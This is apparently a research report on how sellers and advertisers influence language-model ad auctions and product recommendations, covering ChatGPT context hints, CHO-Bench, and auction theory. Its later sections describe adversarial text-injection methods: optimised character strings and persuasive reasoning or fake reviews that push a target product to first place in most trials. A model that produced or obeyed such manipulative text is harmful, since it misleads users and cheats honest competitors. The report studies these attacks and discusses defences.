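# How advertisers can manipulate language models to win placements, and what platforms can do about it

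## How a language model chooses an advertiser, and what a bidder can influence

When someone asks an assistant such as ChatGPT a question, the company that runs the assistant can show a paid ad for a product, matched to the conversation, beside or inside the answer. *CHO-Bench* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026) notes that ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google's AI search all carry such ads. Assistants also recommend products that nobody has paid to promote, often because a web search turned up a page about them, and sellers want those recommendations too. In this report, a placement is any paid or unpaid appearance of this kind. Bidders are the advertisers and sellers that compete for placements, even where no money changes hands, and the platform is the company that runs the assistant, the ranking system and any auction.

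Older search advertising also picked winners by a mix of money and suitability, but platforms now use a language model to judge suitability. The model processes the conversation together with what the bidder has written about itself and produces a relevance score, the platform's estimate of how well an ad or page fits the request. The bidder therefore writes part of the evidence used to judge it. Manipulation here means a change to text or reports that raises a bidder's chance of selection without raising its value to the user.

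### The design problem in 2023

In the established procedure for keyword search, an advertiser bids on a keyword, and the search engine decides how many ad slots to show, predicts how likely a user is to click each ad, and runs an auction on the bids and predictions. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (November 2023), by Feizi, Hajiaghayi and colleagues at Maryland, examined how this procedure would change if the ads appeared in a paragraph of generated prose. Google's token auction, for bidders who submit their own language model, was already circulating, but the Maryland paper seems to have been the first to describe a whole system.

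Feizi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how a computer's processor and memory work together. The ordinary answer explains this, and the sponsored answer also praises "Laptop L" for its powerful processor and ample memory. Four modules produce the sponsored answer. A modification module writes a candidate answer for each advertiser, though either the platform or the advertiser can do the writing. A bidding module collects a bid on each candidate, either anew for each query or under a standing contract. A prediction module estimates how likely the user is to click and how likely the answer is to satisfy them. An auction module then combines the bid with both estimates, picks a winner and sets the charge. Including user satisfaction was new, since keyword auctions usually counted only what the platform and the advertisers gained. Feizi and colleagues suggested the distance between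 the sponsored answer and the original as one proxy for satisfaction.

They did consider hostile advertisers, giving harmful content and spam links as examples, but a cost-saving idea in the same paper looks more important now. Because writing a full answer for every advertiser is expensive, the platform could instead predict each answer's quality from the similarity between the ad's text and the query, and use that prediction in the auction. They wrote that advertisers should "be aware of this indirect measure and bid accordingly", but an advertiser who knows about the measure can also word its ad to score higher on it.

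### One request, from question to placement

Zhang and colleagues reproduce a real case from ChatGPT. A user asked how to build muscle, and ChatGPT showed ads for workout services, fitness equipment and the meal-kit company HelloFresh. The question did not mention meals, but ChatGPT's answer brought up protein, and HelloFresh sells a line of high-protein meals.

To run an ad like that, an advertiser creates a campaign, sets a budget and a bid, and writes a title and a short description. When a user asks a question, the platform gathers candidate ads and ranks them. OpenAI lists the ranking inputs in an undated help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*: the context and intent of the conversation; the ad's title, copy and landing page; context hints (free text that advertisers write for the ranking system and users do not see); and, if the user has personalisation switched on, signals from their wider use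 of ChatGPT. Eligible ads then enter what OpenAI calls a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction", and the winner appears below the answer. Feizi and colleagues had set aside ads in that position as the comparatively easy case.

OpenAI's help page gives no formula for relevance and no weight for it against the bid. For a worked-out mechanism one has to go to research designs. In *LERA* (2026), Sun, Song and colleagues at Peking University, Alibaba and Shandong University describe an auction for ads inside the answer, and their system narrows the field in two steps:

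1. A language model boils the question down to a few keywords. The system converts the keywords and every advertiser's description into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts are close in meaning. It multiplies each advertiser's similarity by its bid and keeps the top few (five, in the single-ad experiments).
2. The language model receives the original question, the surviving descriptions and the option of showing no ad. The system reads off the numerical weight that the model puts on each option and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. These are the final relevance scores, and the highest product of score and bid wins.

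The winner's description then goes into the prompt from which the model writes its answer. The same text, about twenty words in the experiments, therefore affects whether the ad is shortlisted, what final score it gets, and what the answer says.

Unpaid recommendations follow a similar route without the auction. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, divides it into stages. The assistant decides whether to search the web at all. If it does, it retrieves a set of pages, a reranker (a model that reorders retrieved documents) sorts them, and the language model writes an answer from the ones at the top, citing some. A page's chance of a citation is a product of three probabilities:

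P(cited) = P(a search runs) × P(page retrieved, given a search) × P(cited, given retrieval)

Many experiments on steering assistants leave out the first two factors and measure only the last, because the researchers give the model the page themselves. In one study that Martinez reviews, however, 57.8% of ChatGPT runs triggered no web search, so no retrieved page could have influenced those answers. A rewrite that succeeds in these experiments can also reduce how often a page is cited overall. When the SAGEO Arena benchmark included retrieval and reranking in the test, optimising only the body text of pages lowered their final citation rate by about 6%.

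### Four things a bidder controls

The simplest is the bid. ChatGPT advertisers who pay by the click set a maximum price, and OpenAI recommends starting at $3 to $5.

A bidder also gives the platform a title, a description, a landing page and context hints, which influence the ranking but don't determine it. OpenAI tells advertisers in *Create ad groups for ChatGPT* that context hints help determine an ad's relevance, but are not targeting rules and do not guarantee that the ad will appear in particular conversations.

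In some research auctions, bidders submit much more than a bid and a description. In *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024), each advertiser reports a reward function, which assigns a value to every answer the assistant might give. The platform then looks for a way of answering that scores well on the reported rewards, minus a penalty for departing from what the model would ordinarily have written. In Google's token auction, bidders even submit their own language models. When reports shape the answer, a bidder may gain by misreporting its value, preferences or preferred wording.

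Finally, bidders control web pages and tool descriptions that an assistant may read while it works. They can compete this way without an advertising contract, and the platform may not know that they are competing. The effects can be large. Martinez cites experiments by Nestaas and colleagues in which manipulation made an assistant choose some plugins (add-on tools) up to 7.2 times as often.

Auction theory covers bids thoroughly but text much less. An example with small numbers shows why this gap matters.

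### A second-price auction in numbers

A second-price auction charges the winner the least it could have bid and still won. Search engines adapted the idea by ranking ads by bid times click probability. As Feldman and Muthukrishnan explain in *Algorithmic Methods for Sponsored Search Advertising* (2008), the winner then pays, for each click, the runner-up's bid times the runner-up's click probability, divided by the winner's click probability. Replacing click probability with a relevance score makes the auction relevance-weighted.

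Suppose advertisers A and B compete for a single ad slot. A bids $5 a click and has a relevance score of 0.4, so its combined score is 2.0. B bids $3 and has a relevance score of 0.8, so its combined score is 2.4. B wins and pays 2.0/0.8 = $2.50 a click.

Suppose a click is worth $5 to A. A can't do better than bidding $5. To overtake B, it would have to bid more than $6, and it would then pay 2.4/0.4 = $6.00 for a click worth $5. Bidding less than $5 wouldn't help either, because A's own bid never sets the price A pays. A lower bid could only make A lose auctions it would have profited from winning. An auction is a truthful mechanism if each bidder's best strategy is to bid its true value, whatever the others do. The weighted second-price auction is truthful when there is one slot. Feldman and Muthukrishnan point out that the version search engines used for several slots is not truthful,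 though it becomes so under a different payment rule, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism.

Now suppose A keeps the same bid and product but rewrites its text, which raises the model's relevance score for A from 0.4 to 0.6. We define true relevance as the probability that a user who sees the ad clicks on it, which is still 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B.

| | A's original text | A's rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
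| A's combined score | 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 | 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 |
| B's combined score | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 |
| Winner | B | A |
| Price per click | $2.50 | 2.4/0.6 = $4.00 |
| True click probability of the winner | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Platform's expected revenue per showing | $2.00 | $1.60 |

The price per click is higher, but the platform loses money because half as many people click. The user sees the worse match. If both advertisers bid honestly, A makes an expected 40 cents per showing where before it made nothing, B loses the 40 cents it used to make, and the platform also loses 40 cents.

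The pricing formula adds to the damage. It divides by the winner's relevance score, so inflating that score further makes each click cheaper, whereas overbidding to get ahead costs the advertiser money. At a measured relevance of 0.8, A would pay $3.00 a click. At 1.0 it would pay only $2.40, which would leave the platform with 96 cents per showing.

A platform that tracks clicks has some protection, because after enough showings it could notice that users click A's ad 40% of the time and lower the ad's score. OpenAI says it selects ads based on "expected relevance and outcomes", so predicted user behaviour presumably plays some part. But as Feldman and Muthukrishnan pointed out in 2008, a platform can only learn that an ad has a poor click rate by showing it to people, so some poor showings are unavoidable. Feizi and colleagues expected click rates to be even harder to learn for ads woven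 into answers, because the wording changes with every query and any one version rarely recurs.

### What the truthfulness proof covers

The example is consistent with the theorem, which concerns what a bidder should bid once the relevance scores are set. A changed one of those scores, but its best bid was $5 both before and after the rewrite.

Recent truthfulness proofs for language-model auctions cover only advertisers' bids. Sun and colleagues treat each advertiser's description as public and fixed, so the only private information is what a click is worth. Their truthfulness result (Proposition 4.1) reasonably assumes that relevance scores do not depend on the advertiser's bid, but it does not address scores that depend on the advertiser's prose. *LLM-Auction* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) likewise gives every advertiser a private value and a "fixed ad", and defines truthfulness only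 over reports of value. Neither group has made an error, but advertisers may still be able to game a "truthful" auction by changing their text.

Auction theorists knew of a milder form of this problem before language models. *A Dynamic Axiomatic Approach to First-Price Auctions* (2013) repeats an earlier finding that truthfulness can fail in search advertising because the auctioneer has only estimates of the click parameters. Those estimates came largely from users' clicks. When a model computes the estimate from the bidder's own words, the bidder can influence the error directly by changing those words.

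### Where optimisation ends and manipulation begins

A's rewrite would have a different effect if A's true click probability had been 0.6 all along and the model had scored A too low because A's old description was vague. The new text, the new score, the winner and the $4.00 price would be the same as before, but the platform's expected revenue would rise to $2.40 per showing, and A would merely have corrected a mistake. The user would still get an ad they are somewhat less likely to click than B's, but any auction that weighs bids can make that trade. Whether the rewrite was manipulation depends on A's true relevance, which the auction does not measure directly.

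The theory of strategic classification studies how people respond to automated judgements about them. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) contrasts work by Hardt and colleagues on "gaming", where someone alters the features a classifier observes without changing the true label, with work by Kleinberg and a co-author on cases where people can also change the label by genuinely improving. A seller that makes a better product is improving, while one that exaggerates its product description is gaming. A seller that describes an unchanged product more clearly fits neither category well, because it changes only what the model observes, as in gaming, but makes the model's judgement more accurate. Such clarifications should not count as manipulation, since users benefit from the better judgement even though the product is the same.

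People disagree about where legitimate optimisation ends and manipulation begins, because the same technique can be used for both. Adding statistics to a web page is a standard technique in generative engine optimisation (GEO), the rewriting of web content so that AI systems cite or recommend it more often. Martinez reports that in the field's founding experiment, adding statistics raised a source's position-weighted share of the answer from 19.3% to 25.2%. The experiment did not strictly require the statistics to be true. An invented figure may raise a source's share as much as a real one, without helping the reader.

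Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) write in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* that optimization and manipulation "differ in intent rather than mechanism", citing Martinez. But Martinez's criteria hardly mention intent. He requires a page's text to pass four tests: the rewrite preserves the facts and qualifications; a reader can verify the statistics, reviews and references; the page informs the user without giving the model hidden commands; and it discloses its commercial purpose and treats competitors fairly.

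The documents that Li and colleagues class as attacks stay factually faithful to their originals and need contain no hidden instructions, but they match the model's preferences better. Many would pass most of Martinez's tests, and perhaps all of them with honest disclosure. If manipulation is judged by its effect, a truthful rewrite that wins placements only by matching those preferences still counts, because the user gains nothing from it. That seems right in principle but is hard to enforce. Li and colleagues observe that the features such rewrites amplify (statistics, citations, an authoritative tone) are also marks of good, honest pages, so a filter that penalizes those features will penalize honest publishers too.

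*Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) proposes changing incentives instead, through a platform rule that rewards factual content a source can support and penalises suspicious manipulation. In simulations, the rule led to more substantive rewrites and better answers, but a platform would still need a way to recognise suspicious manipulation.

The same difficulty affects measurement. Zhang and colleagues test how far context hints move an ad up a ranking, and they require product claims in the hints to come from the advertiser's own material. They do not independently check whether an ad that rises is a better match for the user, so a higher rank on their benchmark could mean either that the model had underrated the ad before or that it overrates the ad with the hint.

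## ChatGPT Ads: text that advertisers write for the ranking system

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, in a US pilot, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). Advertisers had to spend at least $250,000 and paid $60 for every thousand times ChatGPT showed their ad. By mid-April OpenAI had cut the minimum spend to $50,000, and PPC Land put the lowest reported prices at $25 per thousand. On 5 May OpenAI began opening its self-service tool, Ads Manager, to US businesses and let advertisers pay by the click (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026).

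As of May, people on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan saw the ads, which appear below ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI shows no ads to Plus, Pro or Business subscribers, or to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. Each ad has the advertiser's name and logo, a title of up to 50 characters, a description of up to 100, an image and a link to a landing page.

Advertisers never see the conversations, only totals such as views, clicks and spending. OpenAI decides where each ad goes, even when advertisers buy through an agency. An advertiser therefore can't bid on a particular question as it could on a keyword in search advertising. Instead, it describes what it sells, and OpenAI's system matches its ads to conversations.

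### What advertisers pay for

Advertisers sort their ads into ad groups, each built around one product or customer need, and set a maximum bid for each group. They can bid for views, clicks or conversions (purchases, sign-ups and similar actions after a click). OpenAI's *Ad Groups*, a reference page for developers, gives the example of a $60 bid per thousand views, or 6 cents a view. In one type of conversion campaign, the advertiser sets the most it would pay for a conversion, say $100, but OpenAI still charges it for clicks.

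The billing method determines who pays for a bad match. An advertiser that pays per view wastes money each time its ad reaches someone with no interest in it, so it has a reason to avoid irrelevant conversations. An advertiser that pays per click loses nothing when people ignore the ad, but OpenAI earns nothing for the space. Since May 2026, advertisers have therefore been able to seek placements in a wide range of conversations partly at OpenAI's expense, at least until OpenAI's predictions account for the missing clicks.

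OpenAI says its relevance-weighted second-price auction is meant to maximise value for advertisers and users, but it does not appear to have published a formula for relevance, ranking or price. If the auction resembles the textbook version, a higher relevance score lets an advertiser win more auctions and pay less per click.

### Context hints

Users can't see context hints, so an advertiser can write them to suit the ranking system without worrying about how they would read to a customer. Users can compare an ad's title and description with the landing page and ignore the ad if the two don't match, but they can't check the hints this way.

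OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT Ads* recommends phrases that describe what the advertiser offers, who it helps or when it may be useful. In OpenAI's example, "cushioned everyday running shoes for beginners training for their first 5K" is a better hint than "running shoes". The longer phrase could connect the shoes to a conversation about training plans, even if nobody has mentioned footwear.

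In an earlier version of the same help article, OpenAI described hints as "broad thematic signals" that tell ChatGPT which types of conversation an ad should be eligible for. It suggested using them to cover several related uses of a product and the different ways customers might describe one problem. In the newer version, OpenAI instead asks for additional information about the offering. This is better for the platform because a statement about a product can be true or false, unlike a statement about which conversations the advertiser wants to appear in. However, OpenAI still invites "a list of descriptions or keywords" in its developer reference for when the product might be useful to show.

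According to OpenAI's developer page *Targeting*, an ad group can contain up to 2,000 hints. OpenAI says that advertisers need not reach the limit and should include information that helps describe the ads accurately. One product can have more than 2,000 hints, because the limit applies to each ad group and OpenAI tells advertisers to create separate groups for meaningfully different uses of a product.

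Hints also cost very little to produce. OpenAI bills for views and clicks, and an advertiser's software can write the hints and submit them through OpenAI's programming interface. For the ads themselves, OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* recommends "a high volume and diverse set of ads" so that the system can find more opportunities to show them. Lapis, which sells advertising software, promotes a service that produces more than 1,000 ChatGPT ads for a client and uses the results to generate the next batch, but it recommends only a small set of accurate hints for each group.

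### How CHO-Bench tests hints

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, CHO-Bench, from ranking systems they could run themselves, because outsiders can't add hints to a live ChatGPT ad and see how its ranking changes.

Each test starts with a user's request and a pool of competing ads, usually about ten, one of which is the target. A ranker first orders the pool using only the ad cards, the text that users see. It then orders the same pool again after the researchers give hints to the target ad only. The researchers measure how many positions the target gains and how often it comes first.

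A language model writes the hints from material about the advertiser, mostly facts from its website. For HelloFresh's high-protein meals, the model collected 23 statements about the product and its possible customers, then condensed them into five hints. It had no access to the requests in the test or to the rankings. Zhang and colleagues tried seven kinds of content:

- what the product is, which problems it relieves and what benefits it brings;
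- who might buy it and what those people are trying to get done;
- when someone might use it and how close they are to buying.

An eighth strategy, Unified, drew on all seven. The researchers tested every strategy with two hint-writing models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and four rankers. Two rankers compare embeddings from OpenAI and Qwen models. The other two, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, are language models that read the whole pool and rank it.

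The embedding rankers use a simple formula. Without hints, an ad's score is the similarity between the request and its ad card. With hints, the score becomes

score = λ · sim(query, ad card) + (1 − λ) · max over hints of sim(query, hint)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the card counts. Zhang and colleagues normally set it to 0.5, so the card and the best hint count equally.

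Suppose an ad card has a similarity of 0.40 to the request, and the advertiser supplies three hints with similarities of 0.35, 0.50 and 0.62. The formula ignores the first two hints and uses the third:

0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.51

This ad would previously have lost to a rival with no hints whose card scores 0.45. It now wins, even though neither the ad card nor the product has changed.

The language-model rankers instead pick the hint that seems most relevant to the request, then rank the whole pool with only that hint beside the target's card. Because the order in which ads appear can affect a language model's choices, the researchers ran each ranking with four different orders, using the same four with and without hints.

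### How far the ads moved

Hints raised the average position of the target ads in all five datasets. The ranges below run from the least to the most effective of the eight strategies, with each strategy's effect averaged over both hint-writing models and all four rankers.

| Dataset | Requests and ads | Request–ad pairs | First places without hints | Gain in positions | Gain in first places (percentage points) |
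|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdLib-US | Ads observed in ChatGPT in the US | 1,093 | 17.82% | 0.84–0.96 | 5.42–6.01 |
| AdLib-IN | Ads observed in ChatGPT, mostly in India | 175 | 19.23% | 0.56–0.80 | 6.05–7.50 |
| LM-Market | Marketing-related prompts, with ads from a research library | 387 | 11.68% | 0.90–0.97 | 8.73–9.62 |
| NaiAD | Real user queries, with ads from the same library | 243 | 9.20% | 0.97–1.09 | 9.26–11.15 |
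| E-GEO | Shopping requests adapted from Reddit, with Amazon products | 1,934 | 12.44% | 1.05–1.16 | 13.16–14.40 |

Overall, the target rose by 0.56 to 1.16 positions and came first 5.42 to 14.40 percentage points more often. On the shopping requests, hints more than doubled how often it came first. ChatGPT has little room for ads, so a change of one position at the top can decide whether anyone sees an ad at all.

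Zhang and colleagues report about 1.2 million comparisons, which come from testing 3,832 distinct pairs of request and ad three times in each of 104 combinations of hints and models. About half the pairs involve shopping requests. The repetition makes the averages more stable, but it doesn't add new products or kinds of conversation.

The result holds across models. Of 320 combinations of dataset, strategy, hint-writing model and ranker, 292 showed a statistically significant gain in position, and 256 showed a significant gain in first-place rankings. None showed a significant loss.

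The content of the hints made little difference. Within each dataset, the best and worst of the seven kinds of content were only 0.07 to 0.24 positions apart. Hints about customers and situations did about 0.06 positions better than hints about the product itself, and combining all seven kinds did not consistently help. Content mattered more for some pairings of models, with gaps of up to 0.57 positions, so an advertiser who knew which ranker a platform used might gain from tailoring its hints.

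The type of ranker mattered more. Ads rose by an average of 1.19 positions under the embedding rankers and 0.67 under the language models, but first places increased more under the language models, by 9.81 points against 8.47. With a language model, hints can apparently hurt an ad as well as help it. In one NaiAD test with GPT-5.6 Luna as the ranker, hints about the customer's stage of buying raised first places by 3.6 points but changed the average position by only 0.01, so other ads must have dropped.

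### Why more hints win more conversations

In these experiments the hint-writing models usually chose to write about four hints per ad. To see what quantity does, Zhang and colleagues told them to write exactly 3, 5, 20, 50 or 100, using the Unified strategy. More hints generally meant a larger gain. The paper gives exact figures for ads observed in ChatGPT in the US, with Gemini writing the hints and Qwen's embeddings ranking the ads:

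| Hints per ad | Average gain in positions |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.27 |
| 20 | 2.39 |
| 100 | 3.16 |

Without hints, the average position in this setting was 7.25. With 100 hints it was therefore about 4.1.

This happens because the scoring formula uses only the hint with the highest similarity. In the worked example, the hint with a similarity of 0.35 would have lowered the ad's score to 0.375 if it had been the only one, but the formula ignores it because the ad has another hint at 0.62. After the first hint, each additional one gives the ad another chance to closely match what the user says, and can raise the score but never lower it.

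A simplified model shows how quickly the chances add up. Suppose that any one hint has a 5% chance of matching a random request at 0.62 or better, and that the hints succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one of k hints matches that well is

1 − 0.95^k

which is 14% with 3 hints, 64% with 20 and 99% with 100. Real hints about one product overlap, so their chances are not independent and the true increase is slower. They also run out of new things to describe. In the experiment, each hint between the third and the twentieth added about 0.066 positions on average, while each one from there to the hundredth added about 0.01.

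Adding more hints helped less with the language-model rankers. On the marketing prompts, going from 3 hints to 100 added 1.07 positions with Qwen's embeddings but only 0.29 with GPT-5.6 Luna, with Gemini writing the hints both times. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both kinds of ranker look for the best hint in the list, but a language model then weighs that hint against the competing ads, so a superficially close phrase may not improve the ad's rank.

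Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether ChatGPT uses only the highest-scoring hint when it ranks an ad. That would be a natural design, because OpenAI tells advertisers to use hints for several distinct needs, and a conversation will usually involve only one of them. But we can't infer how the system combines hints from the fact that it limits advertisers to 2,000.

### From the benchmark to ChatGPT

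All four rankers are stand-ins for a system that OpenAI keeps private. They receive no bids, user histories or click records, and unlike ChatGPT's ad system, they don't read landing pages. Leaving out landing pages probably makes hints look more powerful than they are in practice, because most hints in the benchmark repeat or build on facts from the advertiser's site. If ChatGPT already takes those facts from the landing page, a hint adds less.

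The rival ads had no hints, which pushes the result in the same direction. Positions are relative, so if every ad in a pool gained hints, the average position could not change, and only advertisers who wrote better hints, or more of them, would have an advantage. The test is still realistic for some auctions, because hints are optional and an ad with hints will sometimes compete against ads without any.

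Other features of the design may make the results understate what a determined advertiser could do. The hint-writing models had to base product claims on the advertiser's material and wrote without seeing any results. Real advertisers can exaggerate, and they can run different hints in different ad groups and keep the ones that bring in business. ChatGPT advertisers may also submit 20 times the largest number of hints used in the experiment.

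The researchers did not independently check how relevant the ads were, so a single ad's gain might correct an earlier underestimate of its relevance. A gain from a truthful hint that connected HelloFresh with the question about building muscle would be one example.

However, corrections can't explain the average gain. For the marketing prompts and the NaiAD queries, Zhang and colleagues chose each target at random from ten ads, so the targets' correct positions average 5.5, whatever the correct order is. With Unified hints, the targets in both datasets ended up at about 4.3 on average, roughly one place too high. This is an inference from the experiment's design, and it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of which ads were relevant.

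CHO-Bench measures how much influence hints give an advertiser over these rankers, but it doesn't establish abuse. An advertiser who supplies accurate hints while its competitors supply none is following OpenAI's instructions, and the competitors are free to do the same. Finding out how often ChatGPT advertisers use hints to reach people their products don't suit would require data on real hints and what happened after the ads appeared.

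### Ways to limit the effect

Two of Zhang and colleagues' experiments come close to testing defences, though that was not their aim. In the first, they varied λ, the weight on the ad card. With OpenAI's embeddings, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.9 cut the average gain from 1.11 positions to 0.25, and the gain in first places from 9.04 points to 1.35. Qwen's embeddings gave similar results. A platform can shrink the advantage by giving hints less weight. But this also discards most of the honest information in them, so the muscle-building user may never see the meal kit.

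The experiment on quantity suggests that, in the setting with published figures, limiting advertisers to 3 hints would cut their gain by 60%, from 3.16 positions with 100 hints to 1.27. OpenAI's limit of 2,000 is much too high to have this effect if its ranker behaves at all like the one in the benchmark. A lower cap would also have to apply to each product or advertiser, because an advertiser who reached the limit in one ad group could open another. It would restrict products with many real uses the most, such as baking soda, which has a fair claim to more hints than a wedding dress.

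If the ranking system used the average of the hints' scores instead of the maximum, a bad hint would lower the ad's score. No experiment in CHO-Bench tests this, but in the worked example the three hints average 0.49, so the ad's score would fall from 0.51 to 0.445, just below the rival's 0.45. Advertisers would then have a reason to hesitate before adding a hint that matches few conversations.

However, averaging penalises an honest seller whose boots suit both hikers and builders, because a conversation about hiking will match only half the hints. A seller can also avoid the averaging by putting each hint in its own ad group. If the platform then enters the seller's best-scoring group in the auction, it is again taking a maximum, over groups instead of hints, and the score returns to 0.51.

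A more promising approach, also untested here, would be to correct for the number of attempts, as statisticians do when someone runs many tests and reports the best one. The platform could measure how well an advertiser's best hint typically matches a random sample of conversations, then give credit only for the amount by which a match exceeds that level. Suppose the best of 3 hints typically reaches 0.45 and the best of 100 typically reaches 0.58. A match of 0.62 would then earn the first advertiser 0.17 and the second 0.04. Splitting the hints among ad groups would not help an advertiser if the platform made the calculation for the whole product. Products with broad appeal would still lose some credit, because their hints are relevant to many conversations.

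Checking hints against the landing page would address a different problem, false statements. OpenAI already requires advertisers to let its crawlers reach their landing pages, so it has access to the text it would need. It could ignore a hint that promises same-day delivery, for example, if the seller's site lists a delivery time of a week.

A strict check that rejected everything missing from the landing page would conflict with OpenAI's own advice, which asks advertisers to use hints for products, uses and needs that the ad and landing page may not fully cover. The system could instead check only claims about the product and allow reasonable inferences about customers, the rule that Zhang and colleagues gave their hint-writing models. But all the gains in the benchmark came from hints written under that rule. Hints about customers and situations did slightly better than the rest, and they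 are the hardest to check against a landing page.

Users' behavior after seeing an ad would be better evidence. If a hint keeps matching an ad to conversations in which nobody clicks, the platform could reduce that hint's weight and leave the others alone. This would work best for hints that are used often. An ad group with 2,000 hints and 10,000 showings averages five showings per hint, far too few to tell a bad match from a good one that happened to get no clicks. A platform could pool the results of similar hints, or give a new hint less weight until it had built up a record. Either way, an advertiser who submitted thousands of hints would have to wait longer to benefit from them.

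## Product and ad text rewritten to win a model's recommendation

Besides submitting context hints through OpenAI's form, sellers can rewrite the ads and product pages that a model reads before it recommends something. Results vary widely. In one recent experiment, added text moved products from the bottom of a list to first place about 80% of the time, while in another, nine ways of rewriting pages made almost no difference.

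### Searching for text that puts a product first

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) ran an early experiment with ten invented coffee machines in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*. They gave Llama-2, an open model from Meta, each machine's description, price and customer rating, among other details, and asked for an affordable one. Then they added a short text, which they call a strategic text sequence, to one machine's entry and asked again.

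A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word as it writes, so anyone with a copy of the model can calculate how likely it is to open its answer with a particular product. Kumar and Lakkaraju searched for text that raised this probability for their target product, using an algorithm that other researchers had designed to defeat models' safety training. The algorithm repeatedly swaps pieces of the text and keeps the swaps that raise the probability. The search doesn't require the text to describe the product or make sense, and the text it found was a jumble of word fragments and punctuation.

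Llama-2 almost never recommended the first target, the ColdBrew Master, because it cost $199, but ranked it first in most of 200 trials when the text was added. Without the added text, the second target, the $89 QuickBrew Express, usually ranked second and never first. The text often moved it to the top.

All of those trials listed the machines in the same order. When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the list, the text improved the ColdBrew Master's rank in only about 40% of trials and made no difference in nearly all the rest. For the QuickBrew Express, it lowered the rank about as often as it raised it. The search had partly tailored the text to one ordering of the list. Also shuffling the list during the search made the text more reliable for both machines.

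The method also requires a copy of the model, which sellers don't have for ChatGPT or Gemini.

### Training a model to rewrite ads

In *Rewrite-to-Rank*, Ho, Singh and colleagues (2025) rewrote real ads while keeping them readable. They used 10,000 ads from a Microsoft dataset for training and another 1,000 for testing, and generated ten user queries for each subject area. A retrieval system picked the ads whose embeddings were closest to each query, and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote an answer from them. An ad therefore needed both a high place in the retrieved list and a mention in the answer.

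The rewriter is a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. It first learned to imitate a set of rewritten ads, and then practised by reinforcement learning, in which each attempt earns a score and the model adjusts to score higher. The score does not use the ad's retrieval rank or whether the answer mentions it. Ho and colleagues used those two measures only to test the finished rewriter. The training score comes from similarities between embeddings. If q is the query, a the original ad, a′ the rewritten ad and s the average similarity of three competing ads to the query, training minimises

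−[sim(q, a′) − sim(q, a)] − [sim(q, a′) − s] + [1 − sim(a′, a)]

The first bracket is the ad's gain in similarity to the query, the second is its lead over its competitors, and the third is how much it has changed from the original.

The rewriter can't change sim(q, a) or s, so for any given ad and query it is really maximising

2 · sim(q, a′) + sim(a′, a)

The first two goals both amount to similarity to the query, so the formula counts it twice. A rewrite that gains 0.06 in similarity to the query can therefore lose up to 0.12 in similarity to the original ad and still score higher. Similarity to the original is also a weak check on honesty, because changing a two-year guarantee to a five-year one alters a single word and would probably barely change the embedding. The formula does not measure whether the product suits the person asking.

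Ho and colleagues compared the trained rewriter with simpler methods, prompting each either with instructions alone or with two worked examples. Their rank score is 1 for an ad in first place, 1/2 for second, and so on down to 1/5 for fifth, and 0 below that. Inclusion is the share of answers that use the ad, counting only queries where it ranks in the top five.

| Method | Rank score, instructions | Inclusion, instructions (points) | Rank score, examples | Inclusion, examples (points) |
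|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | +0.0051 | +0.91 | +0.0067 | +1.91 |
| Imitation only | +0.0022 | +1.64 | −0.0017 | +1.42 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | +0.0073 | +2.79 | −0.0008 | +1.93 |

These gains are small. Moving from second place to first adds 0.5 to an ad's score, so an average gain of 0.0073 is equivalent to about one ad in 70 making that move while the rest keep their positions. The largest gain in inclusion, 2.79 percentage points, is more substantial, and Ho and colleagues report that it is statistically significant.

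However, inclusion also varies with the original ads, because Gemini's answers differ from run to run. It changed by −0.56 to +0.63 points, depending on how many of the top-ranked ads the researchers counted. When they counted the top 20 or 30 ads instead of the top five, every method lowered inclusion. The measure also leaves out queries where the rewrite pushed the ad out of the top group, so it can miss some of the damage from a bad rewrite.

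### From last place to first

*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects. The researchers chose 200 products in each of 15 categories and collected Amazon's top ten search results for each product. Four commercial models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3) then ranked each set of ten. The researchers tried to promote the last product on the list each time. Without added text, it never reached the top five, because the models largely kept the order they were given.

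The researchers tried three kinds of added text. The first is a string of characters, which they found by running a search like Kumar and Lakkaraju's on a smaller stand-in model. The second gives reasons why a shopper who compared the products would choose this one. The third makes a similar case as a customer review.

A language model drafts the reasoning and the reviews, and the system adds the draft to the product's entry and asks the target model for a ranking. If the ranking is too far from the desired one, the language model revises the draft and the system tries again. Any paying customer of the target model can do this, because it requires only querying the model, not having a copy of it.

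The best kind of text put the target first in 80.3% of trials on average, and in the top five in 91.4%. Jin and colleagues also tested Kumar and Lakkaraju's method on home and kitchen products, again developing the text on a small open model. The table shows how often the target came first.

| Added text | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's method | 32.5% | 31.5% | 33.5% | 30.0% |
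| String | 33.0% | 31.0% | 34.0% | 30.5% |
| Reasoning | 81.0% | 77.5% | 83.5% | 77.0% |
| Review | 79.0% | 83.5% | 82.0% | 78.5% |

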